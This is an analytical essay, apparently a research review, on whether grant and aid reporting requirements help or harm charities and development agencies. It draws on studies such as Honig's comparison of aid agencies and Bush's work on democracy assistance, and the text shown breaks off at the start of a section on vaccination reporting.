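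Bearman also found that funders and grantees disagree about whether things have improved. Of 460 funders, 77 percent said they had simplified their procedures in the previous four years. But 62 percent of 305 grant-seeking organisations rarely or never met a funder that would accept a standard annual report, or no report at all. The grant-seekers were not describing those 460 funders in particular, and funders that care about paperwork are more likely to answer a survey about it.

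Some reporting requirements place a heavy burden on recipients. *Strengthening Monitoring and Evaluation for Women's Rights*, Batliwala's guide for donors, mentions several organisations that needed almost a full member of staff to produce the required information, at a cost their grants did not cover. *Organizational supererogation and the transformation of nonprofit accountability*, Horvath's study of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco, describes a youth employment centre that ended up $19,000 short because a funder required data but wouldn't pay for its collection. The head of an after-school club told Horvath that staff had to teach 35 children to take their own pulses before each basketball game, every day for nine weeks.

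Government funders can be even more demanding. Natsios quotes Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer who asked colleagues just back from overseas posts in the late 1980s how they had spent their weeks. They said legislative requirements, financial controls and disputes with contractors had taken up almost all of their time, leaving next to none for visiting projects or discussing them with local counterparts. Vreeland's figure of "almost 100 percent" is an impression, since she was recalling informal conversations ten years later.

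Buteau and Chu saw no sign in their data that grantees objected simply to spending time on reports. For most foundation grants, then, the complaint must be about what that time produces.

### What the indicators leave out

Natsios uses the term "obsessive measurement disorder" for the belief that counting everything in a government programme will lead to better policy and management. He blames its spread at USAID on the "counter-bureaucracy", meaning the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees who supervise other agencies.

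Natsios backs his maxim about transformational programmes with cases, including USAID's scholarships for officials and others from poor countries. Staff regarded these as the agency's most successful kind of programme, and its own evaluations supported that view. The agency granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. Natsios attributes the decline to demands for results that scholarships cannot show quickly. He doesn't make clear whether the earlier figure is for one year or the whole decade, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

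Natsios also describes the conventions at which Afghans wrote a constitution after 2001. USAID paid for the organisation and logistics, including 62 foreign staff, and for advice from two constitutional scholars. Natsios asks how anyone could have quantified the result, and compares the conventions with the American one of 1787, whose importance took decades to become clear. The Taliban set the Afghan constitution aside after they retook power in 2021. Nobody could have predicted that any better from a written account at the time than from an indicator, so part of the difficulty is judging such work early by any method.

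The best evidence in his essay is a quantitative study that USAID commissioned from university researchers in 2005, covering twenty years of its spending on democracy and governance. The researchers compared many countries over a long period, using two published indices of how democratic each country was. They found that this spending had a significant positive effect, often some years after it ended, but they detected no effect from other American and foreign aid. The result suggests that the effects of work on democracy can be measured, but not by a single project's report written while the project is running.

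Herbert Beckington, USAID's Inspector General from 1977 to 1994, thought the agency needed more scrutiny. He told a Senate committee in 1992 that it managed billions of dollars in arguably the setting most open to fraud and waste that any federal agency routinely faced. Natsios replies that Beckington's audits mostly found missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork, which are normal when weak local institutions help to run a project. He adds that an aid project that finishes on schedule with its papers in order has usually neglected local ownership. That claim is too strong to be useful, because if delay is a sign of good work, a funder cannot tell whether a slow project is strengthening a ministry or achieving nothing. The essay also does not test whether tighter control makes projects fail, a question that later researchers studied using data on project results.

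Women's rights organisations complain more specifically that most frameworks assume steady progress. In 2009 and 2010 the Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID), an international membership body, reviewed more than 50 ways of monitoring and evaluating women's rights work. It also questioned many organisations, including grantees of the MDG3 Fund, a large gender-equality fund. Batliwala and Pittman (2010), in *Capturing Change in Women's Realities*, report that most tools make no allowance for reversals or backlash, even though campaigns that threaten powerful people often provoke them. A group that stops parliament from repealing an abortion law has no new gain to report for the year, however hard it fought.

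In one of their examples, evaluators in India declared a project against domestic and other violence a failure because women were not making more complaints to the police. The women were afraid of the police, some of whom had themselves committed rape. They had begun to deal with violent men through their own communities, with some success, but none of the indicators covered this.

The argument has an obvious weakness, since a group could claim both progress and backlash as proof that it was succeeding. Batliwala and Pittman acknowledge that a setback may just mean the strategy is bad. They also criticise activists who insist that they can only tell stories about their work, not quantify it, because many changes in women's position can be counted. Batliwala recounts that AWID later used a survey to add up the combined achievements of 33 of the MDG3 Fund's 45 grantees.

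### Short deadlines and risky work

Steven Lawry, a researcher at Harvard's Hauser Center for Nonprofit Organizations, argued in Nonprofit Quarterly (2010) that demands for quick, measurable results make managers avoid promising but uncertain ideas. An organisation that loses its funding after one failed experiment can't learn from the failure and try something else. Lawry quoted Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, who called the effect "miniaturizing ambition". He advised donors who insist on short-term measurable impact to stay away from long-standing, complex problems.

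Lawry wants funders to rely more on the judgement of experienced managers instead of prescribing measures. His example is Muhammad Yunus, who developed his ideas about small loans for poor people after walking through villages near his university in Bangladesh. The example shows that observation can produce an important idea, but not that it is enough to tell whether the idea works. Batliwala and Pittman use the same kind of lending as a warning. Evaluations in India found that when women's incomes rose, men often took control of the money and left the women to support the household. Some women also reported more violence. Counts of loans and repayments missed these harms, so someone had to go and look for them.

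Time limits can also make a project that reports honestly look like a failure. Batliwala points out that a three-year project against domestic violence cannot be expected to reduce violence in that time, and may increase the number of reported cases as victims begin to come forward. She recommends that the donor and the grantee agree at the start on what could change within three years, such as how many people recognise the violence as a crime, and pay for a survey before the work begins so that they can measure the change.

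Alnoor Ebrahim's *Accountability myopia* (2005) disputes the assumption that more accountability is always better. Ebrahim argues that organisations become short-sighted when they treat accountability as short-term obedience to rules instead of as a means to long-term social change. They then use evaluation to show that they have complied, and learn little from it. Some funders' own evaluators agree. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation* says the Bank has failed to learn more from evaluating its own projects because learning "has taken a backseat to accountability".

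But accountability can help people learn. Baxter, Colledge and Turner (2017), in *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks*, found that it did so in one of the systems used by Britain's Royal Air Force. Answering to superiors made people more likely to report problems quickly and accurately, but only where reporting a failure improved their reputation; they kept quiet where it damaged their reputation. An air force is very different from a charity, but Batliwala and Pittman describe the same silence among women's groups, many of which don't dare to report setbacks in case they lose their funding. A funder that wants to hear about failures would have to show that grantees who admit them still have their grants renewed.

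### Whose definition of success

In 2005, 65 percent of the organisations in Horvath's study had to disclose information to outsiders. Of these, 74 percent, or nearly half of the whole sample, saw a major discrepancy between their own definition of success and the one imposed on them. Some foundations had chosen general measures so they could compare very different grantees, and might judge a home for old people and a job-training scheme by the same criteria.

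The average number of repeat visits per client shows how misleading a shared measure can be. A health clinic in the study reported 5.2, a musical theatre 3, and a drug and alcohol treatment centre 17.1. The clinic took a repeat visit to mean that the treatment had failed, while the theatre was delighted by it and the treatment centre expected it.

Jessica Horler, who evaluates South African charities, and Kayin Scholtz, who works on early-childhood programmes there, go further. In *Beleaguered NPOs*, a 2025 article in Daily Maverick, they argue that charities which depend on donors reshape whole programmes to suit the donors' aims, even when local people need something else. They accept that measurement can make an organisation more open, but think it also draws attention away from things that are harder to count, such as trust. Ebrahim's idea of myopia also applies here. An organisation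 that treats accountability as a series of ties to individual funders easily forgets that it is also accountable to the people it serves.

British academics and aid workers objected to their government's results agenda on political grounds. Rosalind Eyben, of the Institute of Development Studies in Sussex, and several colleagues formed a network called the Big Push Forward, which held a conference on the politics of evidence in 2013. They supported the use of evidence but asked who decides what counts as a result. They feared that the usual tools favoured problems with a known technical solution over those that are mainly about power. Chris Whitty and Stefan Dercon, the aid ministry's chief scientific adviser and chief economist, defended its approach in an online debate that year. They argued that rigorous evidence protects poor people from policies based on habit or ideology, and that different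 questions call for different methods.

To some extent the two sides were discussing different things. A careful study of whether a type of programme works can save a great deal of money and suffering, but that doesn't mean every organisation running one should report forty indicators a quarter. Thinking those indicators pointless is also not a reason to do without the study.

Funders can also let grantees propose the measures. Amy Berman of the John A. Hartford Foundation in New York told Buteau and Chu that most of her grantees chose their own, and that she mainly stopped them from promising too much. This answers the complaint that funders dictate terms, but it leaves the choice to a charity's staff rather than the people it serves. Batliwala and Pittman describe researchers who wanted to know whether women controlled any household property. When they asked directly, people named the legal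 owner or the head of the family. A woman in a discussion group suggested asking instead what women could sell or pawn in an emergency without anyone's permission. Her question drew on her knowledge of what control meant in her village, and the answers are just as easy to count.

### Reports that nobody discusses

Many grantees suspect that funders file their reports without using them. Buteau and Chu found that only 51 percent of grantees who had been through a reporting or evaluation process had discussed it with the foundation or its evaluator. Grantees gave the process an average of 4.6 out of 7 for how much it had strengthened their work, the lowest rating for anything in CEP's survey. The average was 3.5 among those who had a weaker relationship with the funder and no discussion, and 5.8 among those who had a stronger relationship and had discussed the report.

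Conversation probably helps, but the survey cannot show how much, because foundations tended to hold these discussions with grantees who had larger grants and were already in frequent contact with them. Those grantees might have found the process more useful anyway.

Ken Thompson, a programme officer at the Gates Foundation with between 50 and 110 active grants, said he phoned grantees after about two-thirds of reports, usually skipping projects that were going as expected. Berman, with 15 to 25 grants, discussed every report and took grantees' teams out to dinner. CEP interviewed both because their grantees rated them highly, so they are not typical. Across the survey, staff with fewer grants were more likely to discuss reports. A foundation that wants its reports to be useful may therefore have to hire more people or ask for fewer reports.

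Funders probably do read grantees' reports, despite the suspicion that nobody does. When Mei and Groleger surveyed 96 funders, the most common purposes of reporting were to inform future grant decisions and to report to the funder's own leadership and board. Fewer than half of the funders shared what they learned with the grantees who had supplied it, so grantees never hear from most of the people who read their reports. Other funders may well do worse, since all those surveyed had attended events about alternatives to the usual report.

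### The case for asking

Before funders demanded so many figures, American charities mostly accounted for their work in person. Horvath's interviewees described meals with clients, public meetings, board seats for people who used the service, and word-of-mouth recommendations. These methods convey information that no form can, but they work much better for organisations the funder already knows than for those nobody on its board has heard of. Lawry advises funders to give most weight to a grantee's wisdom, experience and reputation. However, a new organisation has no reputation, and its founders may not sound wise to a programme officer from a different background.

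Suppose two groups apply for the grant to train town officials. One is run by a former colleague of the programme officer who writes beautifully. The other consists of three retired purchasing clerks who have already helped nine towns publish their tenders. If the foundation has announced that it will consider the results of applicants' earlier work, the clerks can cite what they did for those towns. Otherwise, the foundation may decide by how well the applications are written.

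Stated criteria also make it harder to hide failure. If both sides have agreed that 24 towns should publish their tenders by month 24 and only 11 do, someone has to explain the gap, even if there is a good reason for it. Without the agreed figure, an articulate grantee can describe every disappointment as groundwork, and neither the foundation nor the grantee's own staff may notice how little has changed. Thompson said that what helped him and his grantees most was being clear at the start about what a project was meant to achieve. Some recipients agree. The head of a charity for children with special needs told Horvath that even imperfect tools were "better than hype".

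But numbers can also conceal failure. Batliwala describes a South Asian organisation that publicised a survey showing that its loans had raised women's incomes by more than 30 percent. It did not publicise another finding, that the women's daughters were dropping out of school at an equally high rate. A donor who asked for the whole survey rather than one indicator would have learned about the dropouts.

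Public money and tax exemptions strengthen the case for oversight. Horvath traces the growth of American reporting requirements to scandals in the 1990s and early 2000s, when several charity leaders were convicted of fraud or embezzlement. California responded in 2004 with a law requiring annual audits of nonprofits with more than $2 million in revenue. These scandals are a good reason to inspect a charity's accounts, but they have little bearing on whether it should commit to numerical targets, such as a certain number of graduates by a set date.

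### Charities that reported more than they had to

Horvath's study is valuable because it records what organisations did as well as what they complained about. He drew 200 nonprofits at random from the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed their leaders between 2003 and 2005. Ten years later, 171 remained in the sample and 108 answered a second survey. He also read 2,391 of the nonprofits' tax returns, studied their websites and interviewed six accountants.

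Sociologists had led Horvath to expect that organisations would either fill in the forms for show and carry on as before, or adopt the outsiders' criteria as their own goals, a kind of goal displacement. Most instead complied and then volunteered far more than anyone had required. Horvath calls this *supererogation*, a term from moral philosophy for doing good beyond what duty demands.

The clearest evidence comes from a section of the tax return in which nonprofits describe the past year's achievements. The median description grew from five lines in 2002 to 12 in 2015. One after-school club's description went from six words to 42 lines with 51 figures. By 2016, 52 percent of the organisations had hired researchers to evaluate their programmes or given a member of staff the job. Some published bad news. For example, an employment service admitted that only nine of its 24 partner businesses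 had hired anyone from its programmes. The accountants sometimes advised clients to disclose less, and one worried about a client that had attached full transcripts of its meetings.

Horvath concludes that these organisations believed in accountability but objected to how outsiders imposed it, so they used the same tools to describe their work in their own way. This is plausible, and it weakens the view that charities complain about reporting because they have something to hide. The effect of the requirements themselves is harder to judge, because websites became cheap and tax returns went online in the same years, and the study has no comparison group of charities that did not face the new demands. Charities may also list achievements to advertise themselves. Horvath found no statistically significant evidence that concern for image or dependence on particular sources of money explained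 the growth, but a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect.

Fuller reports don't show that the work improved, or that staff divided their time as they would have without the requirements. The charities did yield to pressure over the share of their spending that went to overheads. Rating agencies published this figure for each nonprofit, and few leaders felt able to ignore it, although many thought it meaningless. The average share fell slightly over the decade, to 26 percent, and the head of a Boys and Girls Club said he was constantly unable to pay people because he had to keep the share down.

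## Do aid projects do worse when agencies are under pressure to report?

Natsios argued from his years at USAID that pressure to report damages aid work, but he had no projects run under less pressure for comparison. Honig made that comparison using more than 9,000 projects run by nine aid agencies. Every agency's projects did worse in unstable countries, and on average the drop was larger for agencies with less independence from politicians at home. This supports the view that political pressure can harm aid, but it is weaker evidence about reporting itself than the title of Honig's article, *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, suggests.

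### How Honig compared the agencies

The projects took place in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Evaluators had rated each project's overall success, considering its relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact. Honig converted the ratings to a six-point scale, on which the average was 4.3.

Honig also needed to measure each agency's autonomy. In 2005 donors and recipient countries agreed on the Paris Declaration, a set of principles for more effective aid, and three surveys up to 2010 recorded how far each donor followed them. Honig took five figures from these surveys. Two reflect an agency's political security at home. The first is how much of its aid recipients may spend on goods from any country, since an agency that makes them buy from its own country's firms probably needs those firms' political support. The second is how closely its payments match its forecasts,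 since erratic payments suggest an insecure budget. The other three figures concern how readily an agency gives up control. They cover whether it uses the recipient government's financial systems, uses that government's purchasing systems, and avoids setting up separate offices to run its projects. The agency's autonomy score is the average of the five figures, from 0 to 1.

Honig measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which scores each country every year from 0 to 25 based on its security, government, economy and social conditions. A higher score means a more fragile state. He expected tight control to do the most harm in fragile states because plans go out of date quickly there and, as Aghion and Tirole's theory implies, tightly controlled staff have little reason to find out what is changing.

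Honig couldn't just check whether autonomous agencies had higher ratings, because a 4 at one agency may mean something different from a 4 at another. He therefore used agency fixed effects, which in practice subtract each agency's average from its ratings. This removes any constant differences in how generously agencies rate themselves and in how good their projects are, so the analysis cannot rank the agencies. It can only show how much lower each agency's ratings are in fragile countries than in stable ones, and whether the drop is smaller for agencies with more autonomy.

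To test this, the model includes an interaction term, which is the fragility score multiplied by the autonomy score. In its simplest version:

change in rating per point of fragility = −0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy score

The least autonomous agency in the data has an autonomy score of 0.56, and its ratings fall by about 0.055 for each additional point on the fragility index. The most autonomous has a score of 0.80, and its ratings fall by only 0.006. In 2014 Armenia scored 7 on the fragility index and Nigeria scored 17. The least autonomous agency's ratings would therefore be over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's would be about 0.06 of a point lower. The larger drop is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread. These figures don't show that the more autonomous agency does better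 work in Nigeria, because the model leaves out the agencies' overall rating levels.

The result holds when Honig compares projects within the same country, the same period or the same narrow type of work. But when he adjusts for country and type of work together, the difference between the two agencies' losses shrinks from about half a point to about a quarter of a point and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

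### Nine agencies, one of them unusual

The study covers thousands of projects, but each agency has only one autonomy score, so in effect it compares nine agencies. Honig calls this a key weakness. As one check, he calculated a single figure for each agency, the gap between its average ratings in more fragile and less fragile countries. More autonomous agencies had smaller gaps, and autonomy accounted for 43 percent of the variation, but with nine observations the result fell just short of significance at the 5 percent level. He also estimated the effect of fragility for each agency separately. The last column of the table shows how much an agency's ratings change, in standard deviations of its own ratings, when fragility rises by ten points.

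| Agency | Projects | Autonomy score | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 538 | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.61 | −0.37 |
| GIZ (German technical aid) | 108 | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| KfW (German development bank) | 1,052 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| JICA (Japanese aid agency) | 672 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
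| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 31 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| Department for International Development (DFID), Britain's aid ministry until 2020 | 1,795 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

DFID has by far the highest autonomy score and almost no drop in ratings. The other eight agencies have similar autonomy scores, and among them more autonomy does not go with a smaller drop. Without DFID, the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.1, which is slightly in the opposite direction from Honig's prediction, and weighting the agencies by their number of projects does not reverse it. This rough calculation suggests that the main result depends heavily on DFID. Any other advantage DFID had in fragile countries, such as better staff or more experience, could therefore explain much of the pattern.

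The sample also omits the agencies for which the theory predicts the most harm. Honig calculated autonomy scores for 33 donors, but the 14 with the lowest scores, including the United States, supplied no projects for the analysis. Some agencies don't give their projects an overall rating, and others did not share their data. Honig suspects that insecure agencies are less willing to publish their failures. He expects the missing data to make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one.

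The Devpolicy Blog (2018), reviewing his book on the same subject, criticised it for not separately analysing the World Bank and the conditions it works in. The Bank accounted for 38 percent of the projects in the article, but it is a poor example of an agency under pressure from its own legislature because it does not answer to a single government, whereas DFID and USAID each did.

### What the score and the ratings measure

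The autonomy score includes no count of indicators, targets or reports, so it does not measure reporting. Three of its five figures describe how an agency treats recipient governments, not its own field staff. Honig argues that the same fear of embarrassment makes an agency keep control in both relationships. To check the score, he asked 28 aid specialists how far each agency's local office could make decisions that mattered to its projects. A typical respondent was a senior official managing aid in a recipient country's finance ministry. Their answers agreed fairly closely with the scores, with a correlation of 0.73, and using the answers in place of the scores gave similar results.

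This is good evidence that the score reflects control from headquarters, but headquarters can control staff in many ways besides asking for numbers. The score also doesn't track changes in an agency over time. DFID's score comes from surveys that ended in 2010, so it doesn't capture any effect of the numerical targets introduced afterwards under Britain's results agenda.

The ratings could also be biased, because most come from the agencies themselves. The fixed effects remove this bias if an agency is equally optimistic about all its projects, but not if autonomous agencies are especially lenient about their projects in fragile countries. Honig therefore accounted for who had done each evaluation (project staff, the agency's independent evaluation office or an outside contractor), and the result barely changed. He also read the archived documents of about a dozen World Bank projects without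 knowing their ratings and scored the projects himself. His scores were never more than one point from the official ones. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but an error of one point is nearly twice as large as the biggest drop in the study.

Autonomous agencies might also get better ratings in fragile countries by avoiding difficult work there. Honig tested this with more than 900,000 combinations of agency, country, type of work and year, and found no sign that more autonomous agencies chose different countries or types of work as fragility rose. The test could not detect whether an agency picked the easier of two health projects in the same country.

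### Two projects in South African towns

Honig also wrote eight case studies of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa to see how political pressure affected daily work. USAID's autonomy score of 0.36 ranks 30th among the 33 donors, while DFID's 0.80 ranks second. DFID had its own cabinet minister, a stable budget and strong support in Parliament. USAID reported to the Secretary of State, and by one estimate Congress had earmarked almost 75 percent of the agency's budget. A senior official told Honig that a hostile Congress had kept USAID "under siege" for over thirty years.

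In the mid-2000s both agencies paid contractors to help South African municipalities improve their services, accounts and billing. USAID began with training. A trainer would arrive on an agreed day, teach an agreed topic, often in a conference room, and leave. The trainers then confirmed that the sessions had taken place and recorded how many people they had trained.

DFID's project instead placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years. The advisers chose the specific goals they reported on, and DFID accepted judgements that its headquarters could not verify. The advisers still had to justify their work. In his review of Honig's book, Lant Pritchett distinguishes this kind of accountability, in which people explain why they acted as they did, from accountability based on figures alone.

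USAID's figures were accurate, since people did attend the sessions. But one person involved described the exercise as counting "bums on seats". Michelle Layte, who ran the project towards its end, said that staff chose the indicators because they were easy to count, and that "number chasing" increased as the project tried to reach its target. One person carrying out the project said the team could tell that the training was failing. A team member said that trainers had no authority over municipal staff, who sometimes said they had other priorities. Honig concludes that the targets kept the team from changing the project.

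USAID eventually placed advisers in municipalities for short periods. By some accounts, South African officials had pressed for this after comparing the two projects. The new advisers still had to report things that outsiders could check, such as meetings held and guidelines drafted.

Honig found very little evidence that USAID's training had worked. Municipal officials and project staff told him that DFID's advisers had changed some of the ways municipalities operated, partly because a resident adviser was hard to ignore. He judged DFID's project substantially more successful, though "by no means an overwhelming success".

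The case closely resembles the invented grant for training town officials, and it makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. It doesn't isolate the effect of reporting, because the agencies also used different methods. An adviser who stays for two years may help a town more than a day of training, regardless of the reporting requirements. A fairer test would give every town a resident adviser and require numerical reports from only half of the towns. Another limitation is that the interviews took place in 2013, when people already knew how the projects had turned out. Honig presents the case as an illustration and as suggestive evidence.

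South Africa was fairly stable, so Honig regards it as a hard case for his theory, which predicts that tight control does less harm in stable countries. The damage there may have had more to do with the type of work. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), which he says draws on 14,000 projects (*Managing Better*, 2020), Honig also considers how easily outsiders can measure a task. In his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, he recommends managing by numbers for well-defined tasks such as delivering vaccines, but not for work that depends on judgement.

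Another claim in the summary is that aid agencies achieve better outcomes when they have more room to act independently. The article's statistics cannot support such a general claim, because they compare how steeply agencies' ratings fall, not how good their projects are overall.

Another objection is that the argument assumes motivated staff. *Choices, choices*, the International Growth Centre's commentary on the book, makes this point and suggests hiring better people. If DFID had already done so, its good results in fragile countries might owe as much to its recruitment as to the freedom it allowed. More freedom would then do less for an agency with less committed or less able staff.

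### Money with conditions attached

Later research on international organisations examines the effect of reporting more directly. Governments give bodies such as the World Bank core contributions, which the organisations may spend as they see fit, and earmarked money, which must go to a particular country, topic or project. Between 1990 and 2020, earmarked money grew from almost nothing to more than half of these organisations' resources. Donors usually require extra reports on earmarked money, which let them claim credit for specific results.

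Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined 7,571 projects by the World Bank and four other organisations. They compared projects that had any earmarked money with projects that had none, adjusting for country, type of work and year. They measured performance using ratings of how well the organisation had done its own job, such as designing and supervising the project. Projects with earmarked money performed worse, and donors had to spend more on them to get the same performance. This fits the explanation that reporting and fundraising take up time that staff would otherwise spend on problems in the field.

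Donors may also earmark money for weak projects that they favour for political reasons, which Heinzel and colleagues identify as the main threat to their comparison. They tried to address this with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses differences in funding unrelated to a project's merits. Even if earmarking does cause the decline, the result does not separate the burden of reporting from the effects of restricted spending and of time spent courting donors. The study is also not a fully independent replication of Honig's result, since the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the International Fund for Agricultural Development appear in both data sets.

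*Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid* judged World Bank projects by economic growth instead of official ratings, and also found that earmarked projects had less effect than comparable projects paid for from core funds.

### Managers inside governments

Studies of civil servants avoid some of the problems of comparing aid agencies, because the offices being compared belong to one government. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. They used independent engineers' assessments of how complete each project was, and surveyed management in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed less. The working-paper version puts the shortfall associated with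 incentives and monitoring at 14 percent, and reports that 38 percent of the projects never started.

The engineers had less reason than an aid agency to overrate the projects, so these results are harder to dismiss as biased. Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern across 3,600 projects in Ghana. In a policy brief based on the two studies, the International Growth Centre (2017) warned that civil service reforms built on stronger incentives could backfire.

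Both studies report correlations, however, and managers may monitor an office closely because its projects are already in trouble. The Nigerian paper also attributes part of the harm to poorly targeted incentives and to subjective appraisals by superiors. Critics of indicators recommend subjective appraisal, among other things, so the Nigerian results are evidence against badly run appraisal as well as against indicators.

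In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested cause and effect directly, working with the government of Punjab province in Pakistan and 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. Normally, a separate agency had to approve the paperwork before a seller was paid, and it could delay payment by demanding more documents. The officials said incomplete paperwork was more likely to hurt their careers than overpaying.

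The researchers randomly assigned the officials to four groups. One group got more autonomy, through about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval and an official list limiting the documents the approving agency could demand. Another could win bonuses worth between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither. Over two years the researchers recorded more than 20,000 purchases of ordinary goods such as printing paper, and compared the prices officials paid for equivalent items.

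Autonomy lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. Bonuses alone lowered them by 3 percent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. Both results depended on how promptly the office in charge approved purchases. Where it left many approvals until the end of the financial year, autonomy cut prices by as much as 20 percent and bonuses had no effect. Where it approved purchases promptly, autonomy made no difference, but bonuses cut prices by about 6 percent.

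The experiment is good evidence that some controls cost more than they save. It doesn't support abolishing reports, because the researchers removed prior approval but kept reporting. Offices had to enter the details of their purchases in a new online system. The researchers visited some offices at random to check the goods and found no false entries. Auditors could still examine the cash spending after the end of the year. Paper and cleaning products are much easier to describe in a database than advice to a municipality, so the same arrangement might not work as well for Honig's South African projects. But Bandiera and colleagues showed that officials can have more freedom to decide while still recording in detail how they used it.

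## Does the demand for numbers change which projects are chosen and what is reported?

Honig compared projects that aid agencies had already chosen, using ratings that mostly came from the agencies themselves. A demand for numbers could influence both the choice and the ratings. Suppose a foundation that wants quarterly figures invites proposals to make town purchasing more honest. One group had planned to help local journalists expose rigged contracts, but proposes a training course instead because it can count the officials who attend. Another group trains 150 officials and reports 200. A third fills in the foundation's grid but otherwise does the same work it would have done anyway.

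People who complain that numbers distort charitable work may mean any of these, which have different consequences. When the group drops its plan to help journalists, every figure it reports about the training may be true, but the journalists go without help and nobody sees the loss. When the group inflates its report, it deceives the foundation, although the 150 officials may have had an excellent course. Filling in the grid takes some hours but doesn't change the work. Researchers have studied changes in project choice mainly in aid for democracy, false reporting in vaccination, and compliance on paper in Swedish foreign aid.

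### Aid for democracy

Sarah Bush's *The Taming of Democracy Assistance* (2015) examines aid that governments and foundations give with the stated aim of making other countries more democratic. Much of her evidence concerns the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that the American government set up in 1983 and that Congress funds. In the 1980s most NED programmes supported dissidents, political parties and trade unions that challenged autocrats. Later the NED was more likely to pay for technical work, such as improving local government. Bush calls a project "tame", without implying that it is bad, if it has measurable results and avoids confronting the country's rulers.

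Bush sorted more than 14,000 programmes from over twenty years into 20 categories, such as civic education, elections and aid to dissidents, and classified each category as a whole by whether it was measurable and whether it was regime-compatible. A category is measurable if there are clear indicators of a whole country's progress, such as the number of women in parliament or the World Bank's scores for good governance. It is regime-compatible if rulers would probably not see it as a threat to their immediate survival. Help with constitutions counts as both, while work on elections or human rights counts as measurable but not regime-compatible.

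Bush's policy brief *Confront or Conform?* (2013) gives results for more than 10,000 NED projects. Measurable projects rose from about 20 percent in the 1980s to more than half, and confrontational ones fell from about 80 percent to less than half. The labels describe types of work, not what grantees had to report, so the figures don't show that any particular grantee faced more paperwork. But because each type of work keeps the same label throughout, the rise can't be due only to the new indices that researchers published in those years.

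Bush's explanation begins with the distance between donors and projects. A government may fund an agency, which funds an American organisation, which funds a local one, and the government's officials can see little of what the local organisation does. Organisations need money from donors, which is easier to get with measurable results, and the host government's permission to work, which is easier to get if their projects are uncontroversial. Donors find it harder to supervise organisations based in the recipient countries, and these were more likely to run tame programmes than organisations based in donor countries.

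Bush attributes the change over time to competition and professional staff. In 1985 large international organisations received as much as 90 percent of the NED's grants, but by 2009 their share was around 50 percent because many more small and local groups were applying. She argues that organisations competing for the same grants favour projects with quick, countable results. The share of NED staff with advanced degrees also grew, and she thinks professional training can encourage standard techniques at the expense of an organisation's mission.

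This explanation is hard to test because the Cold War ended and many dictatorships fell in the same decades. *Changes in American grant-making* (Bush, 2015), a chapter of the book, acknowledges the problem and uses a statistical model that considers several influences together. Competition and professional norms were associated with more regime-compatible projects. But *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Heiss and Kelley, 2017) points out that both measures vary only from year to year and are the same for every country in any given year. Almost anything else that grew steadily over the period could explain the change equally well.

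### What Bush's critics dispute

In Carothers, Youngs and colleagues' *Roundtable Review of The Taming of Democracy Assistance* (2016), Richard Youngs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked why measurable work should be tame, since a funder could count the protests it had supported against a government. Bush herself classes elections and human rights as both measurable and confrontational, which supports his point. Demands for numbers therefore can't fully explain why the NED became less confrontational.

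Much of that change may instead come from fear of the host government. Bush found that secret police in Jordan turned up at foreign-funded training sessions for political parties. Larry Garber, who had worked on democracy programmes at USAID, objected that organisations may choose cautious projects to keep people safe rather than to secure their own survival. Bush agreed that it would be irresponsible to ask them to be bolder in such places. The rise in measurable projects is more relevant to the effects of reporting. Bush told her reviewers that this rise resulted from government donors' growing demands for measurement.

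Youngs attributes the taming of European aid to financial rules. After a series of corruption cases, the European Union tightened its requirements, and for two decades most of its money for civil society went to large, formally registered organisations. Protest movements with no accounts department could not qualify. Even if audits don't reduce a grantee's initiative, accounting rules can prevent some groups from getting a grant at all.

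Garber also doubted Bush's decision to count all election programmes as confrontational. He argued that the more common kind now helps a willing government with its electoral commission or voting laws. Bush accepted that her categories have many exceptions, but replied that such errors should add noise to her results rather than bias them. Garber's example probably makes the NED look bolder than it was, so correcting the classification would strengthen Bush's conclusion. Youngs's examples could weaken it. He doubted that help with writing a democratic constitution, which Bush counted as tame, is tamer than support for trade unions, which she counted as confrontational.

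Maryam Deloffre, another reviewer, suggested studying whether organisations use American money for tame projects and French money for confrontational ones. Comparing the same organisation's work for different donors would help separate a donor's influence from the general trend. In Tunisia after the 2011 revolution, though, Bush found that organisations tended to choose tame programmes even when neither donors nor local conditions required them. This looks like Merton's goal displacement, and if it is, organisations might not return to bolder proposals when a funder stops asking for numbers.

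Bush says tame programmes have helped authoritarian rulers survive in at least some cases, for example by making a dictatorship look more democratic. She doesn't claim to have shown that these programmes do less for democracy on average.

### Vaccinations that surveys could not find

False reporting is easier to detect when two people count the same thing and only one of them gains from a high number. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries vaccinate children, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It based the payments on the governments' own figures.

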